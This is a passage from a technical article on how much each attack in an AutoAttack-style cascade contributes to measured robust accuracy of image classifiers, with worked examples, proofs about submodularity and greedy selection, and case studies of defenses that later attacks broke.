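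Copies also distort the Shapley value, but in the opposite direction from unique contributions. With an exact copy of B in the set, B and its copy each have a value of about 13.6, or 27.2 combined. B alone had 20.5, so someone could get more credit by submitting the same attack twice. Carlini and colleagues note that the Basic Iterative Method, an early iterated gradient attack, is almost identical to PGD apart from PGD's random starting point. They advise testers to run one of the two and then a different kind of attack.

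For a cascade, the most useful figures are the marginal drops, reported with the attack order, and the unique contributions. Marginal drops show what each attack added in that order, and unique contributions show which single attack the tester could have skipped. The Shapley value is more useful for comparing the people or ideas behind the attacks.

### When the order can change the final figure

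The drops in the example add up to 47 in every order, because the attacks together break the same inputs. This holds only if an attack's result on an input doesn't depend on what ran before. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) fixes the random seeds of all its attacks for this reason. Even a fixed seed may not be enough if the program draws starting points for a whole batch of images at once, because removing one image from the batch can change the draws for the others.

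Some methods, such as Composite Adversarial Attack (Mao et al., 2021), deliberately start each attack from the image that the previous one produced. The changes accumulate, and these methods must clip or rescale them when they exceed ε. Reordering the attacks can change the final result.

### Why an attack's drop can't grow, and a list of drops can

Running more attacks before a given attack can reduce its marginal drop or leave it the same, but can't increase it. Let B_i be the break set of attack i, and let U(T) be the union of the break sets of a group of attacks T. Attack i's drop after T is the number of inputs in B_i that are not in U(T). If a larger group T′ contains all of T, then U(T′) contains U(T), so the number of inputs in B_i that are not in U(T′) can't be larger. In the example, C's drop is 15 points if it runs first, 5 after A, 4 after B and 3 after both.

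An attack's contribution can't grow when more attacks run before it, a property called submodularity. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) describes coverage functions as the standard example. Liu and colleagues proved that ensembles of attacks have this property by looking at one input at a time. An attack gains an input only if no earlier attack has broken it, and running more attacks first can't make this more likely.

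The four measures therefore always have the same order of size. An attack's unique contribution is the smallest drop it can cause, and the number it breaks alone is the largest. The Shapley value is an average of drops, so it lies between them. *Compensation Design* (2026) proves that the Shapley value is at least the unique contribution for any submodular function that never decreases as players join.

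If an attack doesn't lower robust accuracy at its place in the sequence, it also wouldn't if more attacks ran before it. When Melis and colleagues ran the standard cascade on their model with 67.8% robust accuracy, FAB-T broke none of the images that had survived APGD-CE and APGD-T. It would also have broken none if it had run last, so its unique contribution among the four attacks on those images was zero. But they ran the attacks in only one order, so their results don't show whether APGD-T was necessary. FAB-T might have broken the images that APGD-T broke if it had run second.

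Submodularity applies to an attack's marginal drop in points but not to its break rate, which is the share of surviving inputs that it breaks. The break rate can rise as attacks are added before it. If attack A breaks 40 of 100 inputs and attack B breaks 15 others, B's marginal drop is 15 points in either position. B's break rate is 15% if it runs first and 25% if it runs second, because only 60 inputs are left.

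Submodularity also compares an attack only with itself in another position. It doesn't limit the drop from the next attack in the list, which may have a much larger break set, so the drops in the order C, B, A can rise from 15 to 31. This can also happen in real cascades. On the network by Pang and colleagues with the oversized logits, the drop is 4.04 points for APGD-CE and 89.48 for APGD-T. A small drop at one stage of a fixed order is therefore no evidence that the next drop will be small.

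In a greedy order, where the tester always runs the attack with the largest drop next, each drop is no larger than the one before it. Suppose the tester runs attack G and then H. Running H in place of G would have produced a drop at least as large as H's actual drop, but no larger than G's, because the tester chose G. In the example, the greedy order is B, C, A, with drops of 42, 4 and 1.

A greedy order also puts an upper bound on how much the remaining attacks can add. If the latest attack lowered accuracy by d points, each attack still in the pool can lower it by at most d more, and m of them together by at most m times d. Choosing attacks greedily requires knowing the drop from every remaining attack at every step, which takes much more computation than running a fixed list. The bound applies only to attacks in the pool.

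### How good is a greedy choice of attacks?

Suppose the tester can afford only K attacks from a large pool and wants them to break as many inputs as possible. Finding the best K can require checking every combination. Mathematicians proved in 1978 that greedy selection always achieves at least

1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K

of the best possible result. This is 75% for two attacks and 68% for four, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The theorem has three conditions. Breaking nothing must count as zero, adding an attack must never reduce the total, and the function must be submodular. A union of fixed break sets satisfies all three.

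To prove the bound, let M be the number of inputs that the best set of K attacks breaks, and g the number that the greedily chosen attacks have broken so far. Adding all K of the best attacks now would break at least M − g more inputs. By submodularity, their separate drops at this point add up to at least that gain, so one of them must have a drop of at least (M − g)/K. The greedy choice has the largest drop of any remaining attack, so each step closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap, M − g. After K steps, the gap is at most ((K − 1)/K)^K × M.

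Greedy selection can miss the best set of attacks. Suppose P breaks inputs 1 to 4, Q breaks inputs 5 to 8, and G breaks inputs 2 to 6. A greedy tester with time for two attacks picks G and then Q, which together break 7 inputs, while P and Q together break all 8. Still, Nemhauser and Wolsey showed that no method limited to about the same amount of computation can have a better guarantee (*Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, 1978).

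The guarantee is weak for testing robustness. If the best four attacks in a pool would break 50 of 100 inputs, the theorem ensures only that the greedy four break at least 35, so the measured robust accuracy could be as high as 65% instead of 50%. The guarantee also applies only to the model and inputs on which the tester compared the attacks. If the pool is small and the tester already has every attack's result on every input, the theorem is unnecessary, because ten attacks have only 1,023 combinations and a computer can check them all.

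The theorem assumes that all attacks take the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues instead divide each attack's gain by the number of iterations it uses and prove that the resulting ensemble achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same total number of iterations.

### What a cascade throws away

Later attacks in a cascade skip the inputs that earlier ones have broken, so the log lacks the information that most of these measures need. If attacks A, B and C run in that order and break 40, 4 and 3 new inputs, the tester knows that A breaks 40 when run alone and that C's unique contribution is 3. But B could break anywhere from 4 to 44 when run alone.

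Two different sets of attacks can produce the same log. In the example, B breaks 38 of A's 40 inputs, and leaving out A would change the result by 1 point. But suppose B could break only the 4 inputs recorded for it, and C only its 3. The log would still read 40, 4 and 3, but leaving out A would change the result by 40 points. A tester who has only the log therefore can't conclude that A was essential.

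With three attacks, broken inputs fall into up to seven groups according to which attacks break them, but the cascade records only three numbers. With four attacks, there are up to 15 groups and four numbers. Running every attack separately and publishing only the totals doesn't give the sizes of these groups either, because the totals don't show which inputs more than one attack breaks.

Such totals do limit how large an attack's unique contribution can be. If a tester leaves out one attack, robust accuracy can't rise above what the strongest remaining attack leaves on its own. When Croce and Hein ran the four attacks separately on one CIFAR-10 model, FAB-T, the strongest, left robust accuracy 2.17 points above the combined figure for all four, and APGD-T left it 2.80 points above. FAB-T's unique contribution is therefore at most 2.80 points, and that of each of the other three attacks is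 at most 2.17.

To get exact overlaps and Shapley values, the tester has to run every attack on every correctly classified input and save each result. Liu and colleagues did this in advance for the images they used to choose attacks, and could then calculate the success rate of any ensemble without running it. Running every attack on every input uses all the computation that the cascade would have saved.

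Measuring unique contributions takes less work than running every attack on every input, because the tester can stop attacking an input once two attacks have broken it. That input can't belong to any attack's unique contribution. To measure the unique contribution of only one attack, the tester can run it last. AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, so the final drop in accuracy in its log is Square Attack's unique contribution. Carlini and colleagues expect this number to be very small, so a large one suggests gradient masking.

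### Exact drops and sampling error

A drop in robust accuracy on a fixed test set is an exact count of inputs. If C breaks three inputs that A and B could not, three fewer inputs count as robust. That count has no statistical error, however small the drop.

Sampling error comes in when the test set stands for all the images that the model might encounter. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives the attacks, the standard error, the typical distance between p and the share among all such images, is

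√( p(1 − p) / n )

A robust accuracy of 71% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. Melis and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, where a robust accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 65% to 71%. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000 images, on which a model with 40% robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

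The standard error of 0.45 points for the accuracy doesn't apply to a drop of 0.1 points, because the accuracies before and after the attack come from the same images. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy images, both accuracies are too high and their difference hardly changes. The drop has its own standard error, given by the same formula with the drop in place of p. For 10 images out of 10,000, it is about 0.03 points, so a drop of 0.1 points is roughly three times its standard error.

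The size of the test set matters more when the drop is zero. On 1,000 images the smallest possible drop is 0.1 points, and an attack that breaks one image in 2,000 will probably break none of them. If an attack breaks no survivors in a sample of n images, the 95% upper limit on its drop among all images is about 3/n, which is 0.3 points for 1,000 images and 0.03 points for 10,000.

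## How much does each added attack contribute on real models?

On image classifiers made robust by adversarial training, the first attack in the standard cascade breaks by far the most images. The second usually lowers robust accuracy by a few more points, and the last two add almost nothing. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images at each step, usually with a short version of PGD, and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly.

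### The 49 models of 2020

In Croce and Hein's tests of 49 deterministic models, most of the large drops from published robust accuracy came from one attack, APGD-T. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure on 13 models, and on 12 of these, APGD-T alone gave a result within 4.3 points of that from all four attacks. The exception was the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose output changes discontinuously as the pixels change.

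Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on every model. On 33 of the 49 models, the combination gained at most 0.1 points over the best single attack. On all six models trained to resist L2 changes, the gain was zero to the precision reported, so APGD-T broke every image that any of the four attacks broke.

Two CIFAR-10 models show the range in how much each added attack contributes. Carmon and colleagues trained the first adversarially, using extra unlabeled images. The other is the second of Wang and Zhang's two networks.

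| Robust accuracy (%) | Carmon and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69 | 92.82 |
| APGD-CE alone | 61.74 | 69.62 |
| APGD-T alone | 59.54 | 29.73 |
| FAB-T alone | 60.12 | 29.10 |
| Square Attack alone | 66.63 | 66.77 |
| All four | 59.53 | 26.93 |
| Published by the developers | 62.5 | 66.9 |

APGD-CE lowered the Carmon model's accuracy by 27.95 points, and APGD-T lowered it by at least another 2.20. FAB-T and Square Attack together lowered it by at most 0.01 more, because another attack succeeded where APGD-T failed on only one image in 10,000.

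The Wang and Zhang model, where the combination gained 2.17 points over FAB-T alone, is atypical. APGD-CE left its accuracy 40 points higher than APGD-T did, compared with 2 points on the Carmon model, which suggests that the cross-entropy gradient works poorly for attacking this network. The developers' own figure is close to what APGD-CE leaves, so their evaluation may have had the same weakness. The combination beat the best single attack by more than 1 point on only five of the 49 models, and on all five the published robust accuracy was at least 23 points too high. Combining attacks helped most on models with problems in their gradients or their original evaluation.

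### One full run, stage by stage

A published log of AutoAttack on a stronger model, RaWideResNet-70-16, shows what happens in an actual cascade, which totals for separate attacks don't show. The model is a large convolutional network whose developers added 50 million synthetic images to its training data. The log covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. With no attack, the network classifies 93.27% of the images correctly, so 9,327 entered the first stage.

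The log lists the accuracy after each attack and the total time so far. The differences between consecutive lines show how much each attack lowered accuracy and how long it took.

| Attack | Images attacked | Images broken | Break rate | Robust accuracy afterward | Time for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 9,327 | 1,937 | 20.8% | 73.90% | 1,816 s (0.5 hours) |
| APGD-T | 7,390 | 282 | 3.8% | 71.08% | 12,545 s (3.5 hours) |
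| FAB-T | 7,108 | 1 | 0.01% | 71.07% | 22,816 s (6.3 hours) |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 0% | 71.07% | 47,440 s (13.2 hours) |

The whole run took 23.5 hours. The last two attacks used 83% of that time and broke one image.

APGD-CE took about one second of computing per image it broke, and APGD-T took about 44 seconds. FAB-T ran for more than six hours to find its one adversarial example. A tester who stopped after APGD-T would have reported 71.08% robust accuracy after four hours, while the full run gave the 71.07% that RobustBench lists. Some neighboring models on the leaderboard are only 0.03 points apart, and even there a single image would rarely change a ranking.

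APGD-T broke at least four images in each of the 29 batches, most of which held 256 images, so its result does not come from a few odd ones. FAB-T succeeded in one of 28 batches.

Square Attack's unique contribution in this run was therefore zero, and FAB-T's was at most one image. The 95% upper limit on the drop in robust accuracy from Square Attack across similar images is about 0.03 points, but that limit applies only to this model.

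### The same cascade on three more models

Melis and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for other networks. They built a version of AutoAttack whose parts they could switch on and off, and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a fixed random seed. Of their three ordinary models, M1 is a wide convolutional network, M2 is a much smaller one, and M3 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The training data for M1 and M2 included additional images from generative models. A fourth model, M4, has misleading gradients, and Square Attack did make a large difference on it.

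For each model, they ran APGD-CE alone, then the first two attacks, then the first three, then all four. They recorded the attack success rate and the average number of queries per test image. These are the results under the L-infinity limit, without random starts.

| Attacks run | M1: success | M1: queries | M2: success | M2: queries | M3: success | M3: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 38.8% | 186 | 40.3% | 195 |
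| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 41.4% | 1,260 | 41.8% | 1,262 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 41.4% | 2,859 | 41.9% | 2,848 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 41.4% | 5,792 | 41.9% | 5,755 |

Melis and colleagues define the success rate as the share of test samples for which the attack finds an adversarial example. This must include images that the model gets wrong with no attack, although the definition doesn't say so. RobustBench lists M1 at 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy on the full test set, so all four attacks together change the prediction from correct to wrong on about 25% of the images. In the table, APGD-CE alone has a higher success rate, 28.6%.

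The results for the other two models are consistent with this. Subtracting the final success rates from 100% gives 67.8%, 58.6% and 58.1%, and RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 67.31%, 58.63% and 57.58%. The differences are well within the sampling error for 1,000 images, so the success rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

This affects only the first row. About 7.6 points of M1's 28.6% are images that the network misclassifies without any attack, so APGD-CE broke about 21% of the test images, slightly more than in the RaWideResNet run. The increase from one row to the next is the added attack's marginal drop. APGD-T lowered robust accuracy by 3.6 points on M1, 2.6 on M2 and 1.5 on M3. FAB-T broke one more image on M3 and none on the other two, and Square Attack broke no more on any of them.

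Under the L2 limit of 0.5, APGD-T added between 1.1 and 1.8 points, and the last two attacks added nothing on any of the three models.

Melis and colleagues repeated all of this with random starting points switched on and off, and with and without averaging gradients over random transformations, a technique meant for models with internal randomness. With three models and two norms, this made 24 full cascades. APGD-T added between 1.1 and 3.9 points in these runs. FAB-T broke one more image in each of five runs, and Square Attack broke one more in a single run. Because the runs share the same images and models, they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests.

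Random starts had little effect on the final success rate. Without the averaging, switching them on added one successful image on M3 under the L-infinity limit and none on M1 or M2. Under the L2 limit, it changed nothing. On M3, random starts slightly lowered the success rate of APGD-CE alone, from 40.3% to 40.0%. Across all four settings, the final number of successes for a given model and norm varied by at most two images. With one fixed seed, a difference that small could be chance, and Melis and colleagues call the effect negligible and inconsistent.

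### How much of APGD-CE's work could APGD-T have done?

In each of these cascades APGD-CE has the largest drop, but it also runs first, so its unique contribution could be far smaller. The experiments on M1 to M3 can't measure that contribution because APGD-CE was part of every run.

A comparison by Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, supplies the missing runs. They were developing a cheaper attack, and for eight adversarially trained networks they measured robust accuracy under APGD-CE alone, under APGD-CE and APGD-T together, and under APGD-T alone. Four of the rows are:

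| Model and limit | APGD-CE | APGD-CE and APGD-T | APGD-T alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 70.28% | 67.31% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 44.06% | 38.82% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity | 37.43% | 31.30% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.45% | 83.63% | 83.63% |

APGD-CE breaks the most images in the cascade, but it was close to redundant on these eight networks. Leaving it out changed the result by at most 0.03 points on each network. In some rows APGD-T alone did very slightly better than the two attacks together. That could not happen if APGD-T had the same starting points in both runs, so differences this small are noise between runs.

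Running APGD-CE first didn't save time either. APGD-T alone was faster than the pair on all eight networks. On M1, APGD-CE took 272 seconds and shortened APGD-T's run by only about 105 seconds. One likely reason is that the images APGD-CE breaks are easy ones, which APGD-T would break at one of its first targets.

Older models show some exceptions. On the standard CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, APGD-T alone reduced accuracy to 44.28% in the 2020 tests and all four attacks together reduced it to 44.04%, so the other three fooled the model on 24 more images.

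APGD-T's contribution also depends on the dataset. When it ran after APGD-CE, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested under the L-infinity limit, and by more than 5 on both CIFAR-100 networks. The largest drop, 6.1 points, was on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With more classes, there are more ways for an untargeted attack to push an image toward a poorly chosen class. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the drop was 4.3 points on a dataset of house-number photographs, which has only ten classes, as CIFAR-10 does.

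These runs also give a second check on the last two attacks. RobustBench reports 67.31% for M1 under all four attacks, the same as Al-Najjar and Jelasity got with two. For a larger network from the same developers, the figures are 70.69% with four attacks and 70.73% with two, a difference of about four images in 10,000. Because the runs were separate, some of that difference may be noise.

### Why the last stages cost the most on robust models

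Each attack uses its whole query budget on an image it can't break, so the attacks after APGD-CE use up to 9,527 queries on an image that survives them all. Each percentage point of robust accuracy adds about 95 queries to the average per test image.

Scionis and colleagues' query counts for 30 robust models fit this estimate closely. Under the L-infinity limit, AutoAttack used an average of 195 queries per image on a model with 0% robust accuracy, 3,031 on one with 29.6%, and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. The last model took 34 times as many queries to test as the first.

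On M1, later attacks in the cascade broke far fewer images per query. APGD-CE used roughly 900 queries for each image it broke, and APGD-T used about 35,000. The last two attacks, FAB-T and Square Attack, used 5.2 million queries between them on the 1,000 images and broke none. They accounted for 78% of the queries and 77% of the running time.

Running time is roughly proportional to the number of queries. In the RaWideResNet run, a query took between 0.9 and 1.3 milliseconds at every stage, so a tester can estimate how long a full run will take from the number of examples that survive the first two attacks.

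As defenses improve, the cascade will spend more of its time on attacks that have been finding nothing on models of this type.

### Would it be safe to stop after two attacks?

Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models, and running the full cascade only when the tester suspects that the gradients are misleading. On M1, this cuts the run from 2,449 to 556 seconds without changing the result. On RaWideResNet, it would have saved 19.5 hours and raised the reported accuracy by 0.01 points.

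They note that they tested a small set of models, with one group of attack settings, on part of one dataset. With 1,000 images, they can't rule out a drop of up to 0.3 points, but the larger runs by Al-Najjar and Jelasity and the RaWideResNet log make a drop that large unlikely for CIFAR-10 models of this kind.

A harder problem is that the tester has to know beforehand that the model is a standard one, and Square Attack is one way to find out. Skipping it because the gradients look fine removes a check on that judgment, though a short run on a few hundred surviving examples would restore some of that check with a fraction of the compute.

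Adversarial examples may also remain when FAB-T and Square Attack produce no drop in robust accuracy. For 11 adversarially trained models, RobustBench lists a best known robust accuracy slightly below AutoAttack's. According to RobustBench, the lower figures come from the developers' own evaluation, which added MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at each wrong class in turn. The differences range from 0.01 to 0.13 points, with the largest on M2 (58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% in the developers' evaluation). FAB-T and Square Attack broke nothing on M2 in any of the runs by Melis and colleagues, but MultiTargeted found more adversarial examples. A gap of 0.13 points is about one image in a sample of 1,000, so those runs could easily have missed it.

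Shortening the attacks that work introduces more error than dropping the ones that don't. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. For some of its ImageNet experiments, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses only a targeted APGD with 40 iterations and three restarts. It estimates the error compared with full AutoAttack at roughly 1 to 2 points. That is more than the last two attacks contributed on any of the CIFAR-10 models M1 to M3, and about a hundred times what they contributed on RaWideResNet.

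## When has a cascade looked finished too early?

An attack that breaks no images can be followed by one that does. On one model, Square Attack broke 109 images right after FAB-T had broken none. On others, a further attack lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 50 points after the whole cascade had stopped breaking images. On ordinary adversarially trained models, however, FAB-T breaks almost no images, and Square Attack breaks none after it.

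### Eleven points after a zero

The late success was against M4, which Melis and colleagues tested alongside their three ordinary models. M4 is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, defended by k-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues' method of keeping only the largest activations in each layer. These are the results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the L-infinity limit, without random starts.

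| Attacks run | Success rate | Robust accuracy | Images broken by the added attack | Queries per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.3% | 35.7% | | 142 |
| + APGD-T | 75.6% | 24.4% | 113 | 629 |
| + FAB-T | 75.6% | 24.4% | 0 | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 86.5% | 13.5% | 109 | 1,818 |

A tester who stopped at the first attack that broke no images would have reported 24.4% robust accuracy, nearly twice the final figure. That attack, FAB-T, used 638,000 queries on 244 images without breaking any. Square Attack then broke 45% of the same images, a higher rate than APGD-T's 32%. In all four combinations of random starts and gradient averaging, FAB-T broke no images and Square Attack broke between 96 and 109.

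The zero has the same cause as FAB-T's failure on Xiao and colleagues' own network. The output jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which activations are the largest. These jumps make FAB-T's linear approximation of the boundary inaccurate, but they don't cause the same problem for Square Attack.

FAB-T's zero was therefore weak evidence that Square Attack would fail too, because Square Attack doesn't have the weakness that stopped FAB-T. It was better evidence about other attacks that approximate the boundary by a flat plane.

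### When gradient attacks agree with one another

On MNIST, the three gradient attacks often give similar robust accuracies, all of them too high. The table shows the robust accuracy that each attack leaves when run alone on three of the networks Croce and Hein tested at an L-infinity limit of 0.3.

| MNIST network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
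| Ding and colleagues | 94.58% | 94.62% | 95.37% | 91.42% | 91.40% |
| Network with a proved lower bound | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

On the network by Jang and colleagues, Square Attack left robust accuracy 5.56 points lower than the best gradient attack did, although the other results seemed to have converged. The three gradient attacks finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the developers' own figure, 94.61%, was in the same range. Adding all three gradient attacks to Square Attack broke only one more image out of 10,000. On eight of the nine MNIST networks, Square Attack left robust accuracy between 0.6 and 5.6 points lower than the best gradient attack did. Either kind of attack completely broke the ninth.

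The gradient attacks all rely on the model's gradients, so when those are uninformative, the attacks tend to fail on the same images. Mądry and colleagues had noticed a possible cause in their own robust MNIST network, where some first-layer filters had become thresholds that output zero below a certain brightness. Where a filter outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, even though a larger change to the image could still alter its output.

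The network in the last row has a proved lower bound only 0.64 points below the combined figure, so further attacks could lower that figure by at most 0.64 points. Without Square Attack, a tester who relied on the best gradient attack would have reported a figure at least 0.92 points too high.

### k-winners-take-all after the full cascade

M4's cascade ended with a drop of 10.9 points, which is a reason to expect further attacks to find more. Nobody has published a continuation for M4, but there is a longer record of attacks on Xiao and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, which is larger and uses the same defense.

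Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their network. The cascade of four standard attacks reduced this to 18.50%. The best known figure on RobustBench is 7.40%, from one run of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack, both of which were already in the cascade. The extra runs fooled the network on 60% of the images that had survived the cascade, because each restart of Square Attack tries different random squares and a single run of 5,000 queries was far too short for this network.

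Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defense on another network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and designed their attack around the jumps. The loss of such a network is jagged at close range, but its average over a small neighborhood is smooth. An attacker can estimate the slope of that average without using the network's own gradients, by sampling n random directions u₁, …, uₙ and comparing losses:

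slope ≈ (1 / (nσ)) · Σⱼ [ L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x) ] · uⱼ

Here σ is the size of the small changes. Directions count positively if they raise the loss and negatively if they lower it. Tramèr and colleagues made an estimate of this kind from 20,000 small changes at each of 100 PGD steps. This took about 2 million queries per image, roughly 200 times the standard cascade's maximum, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The adversarially trained network was more robust without the special activations, so the defense had reduced robustness.

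The 0.16% is for a different network, so it can't replace the 7.40% on the leaderboard, but that result makes it hard to believe that 7.40% is close to the true value.

### Defenses added to a robust network

Other defenses add a component to an adversarially trained network that is meant to make it more robust. Two of these defenses did well under AutoAttack but then lost all of their apparent advantage.

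One defense adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by following a differential equation. Its designers chose the equation so that nearby starting points settle at the same stable end point, which should make small changes to the image die away. The defended network kept 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for the underlying network. But the best known estimate of the defended network's robust accuracy is 64.20%. To get it, the testers ran APGD on the underlying network and then showed the resulting images to the defended network. Together with AutoAttack's own images, these transferred images fooled the defended network on 708 more test images than AutoAttack did alone.

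Transfer works here because the two networks share most of their layers. An image that pushes the shared layers toward the wrong class usually does so whether or not the block follows them. If the block's gradients are uninformative, the attacker can leave the block out during the search and put it back for the final check.

MeanSparse, from 2024, adds an operator to the network after training. The operator removes small variations by replacing each activation close to its average value with the average itself. Within that range the output is flat, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues used against pixel rounding, also works here. It uses a smooth substitute for the operator on the backward pass. Adding BPDA to both versions of APGD, with no other change, lowered the robust accuracy of the largest MeanSparse network from 75.28%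 to 73.10%. This took it from above to below the 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 leader, a plain adversarially trained network.

| Defended network | Base network, best known | Defended, AutoAttack | Defended, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
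| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the defense shows a gain of 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack and a loss under one suitable attack. The losses remove the evidence that the defenses help, but they don't prove that the defenses do harm, because all of these figures are upper bounds and someone may still find a stronger attack on a base network.

The base network in the third row is the RaWideResNet on which FAB-T and Square Attack together broke one image. Nobody has since entered a lower robust accuracy for it. After a single operator was added to this network, the same cascade with the same settings overstated robust accuracy by more than 3 points.

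RobustBench has a column that flags potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, based partly on warnings that AutoAttack raises automatically. The entries for k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE are flagged, but the three MeanSparse entries are not.

### How often does a later attack succeed?

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity limit had 99 entries. For 16 of them, the best known robust accuracy was lower than the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

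| Gap between AutoAttack and best known | Entries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points | 2 | k-winners-take-all (11.10), neural ODE (7.08) |
| 2 to 5 points | 2 | MeanSparse (3.14 and 2.18) |
| 0.2 to 2 points | 1 | MixedNUTS, which combines two networks (0.37) |
| 0.01 to 0.13 points | 11 | Adversarially trained networks |
| None | 83 | |

About 4% of the entries therefore have a large known gap. That is a minimum, because a gap is known only if somebody ran a stronger attack and reported the result. The count depends heavily on which entries faced such an attack. The 11 small gaps, which MultiTargeted uncovered, all come from three papers that account for only 12 entries. Among the other 87 entries, only five have a known gap. The adversarially trained networks among those 87 probably resist MultiTargeted no better, but the leaderboard has no MultiTargeted results for them.

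On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, four of the 38 entries have a gap between their AutoAttack accuracy and their best known robust accuracy. The gap is 2.53 points for MeanSparse and 0.11 for MixedNUTS. The other two gaps, of 0.01 and 0.06 points, are on ordinary adversarially trained networks and were found with MALT, Melamed and colleagues' method for picking better target classes. If every network were tested with one more good attack, most would probably show a tiny gap.

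Scrutiny is also uneven for large gaps. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially against models whose AutoAttack result carries the flag. This is sensible, but unflagged defenses get less attention. On CIFAR-10, the flag was right both times it appeared but missed two of the four large gaps. Another 32 entries, nearly all from 2020 or earlier, have no verdict in the flag column.

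The RobustBench leaderboard also excludes some of the defenses most likely to have large gaps. It accepts only models with no randomness and no test-time optimization loop, on the grounds that defenses breaking these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. A tester with an unusual defense should therefore not assume that its chance of a large error is 4%.

### What people find when they attack one defense at a time

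The rate was very different for the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They selected published defenses to illustrate a variety of ideas, chose the list before they knew the results, and reported every case. These were new kinds of defense, while most RobustBench entries are variations on adversarial training.

One of the 13 shows how the gains in a sequence can shrink and then grow again. The defense trains several networks whose predictions are supposed to differ from one another, and its developers had reported 48% accuracy at a limit of 0.01 on CIFAR-10. They had tested it with PGD and several close relatives, each with 10 steps of ε/10. Ten such steps add up to exactly ε, so an attack starting from the original image can reach the edge of the allowed region only if it never changes direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

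1. Tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. Raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%.
3. Repeating the attack three times on each image cut it to 7%.
4. Running another kind of attack, called B&B, on the images that were left cut it to 0%.

The drops were 22, 16, 3 and 7 points. The 7% remaining after the third stage were robust only to PGD, and the fourth stage broke them all. A tester who stopped after the third stage could have concluded that they were truly robust, since three runs of a strong attack had added so little. Restarts test whether an attack's random starting point matters, so a small gain from them is no reason to expect a small gain from a different method.

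Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This applies to AutoAttack too, because a fixed cascade is a single attack made of four parts. Four of the 13 defenses also appear in Croce and Hein's tests. On two of those four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack can't run directly on several of the others, such as those that reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

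A more recent defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, had better evidence behind it than most. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. The 2024 paper that proposed it reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. When an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it toward "cat", the result looked like a cat. Earlier work had found such interpretable changes in networks that really were robust.

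Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its published code and attacked 100 test images. Because the model is randomized, they averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
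| + transfer from a simplified model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

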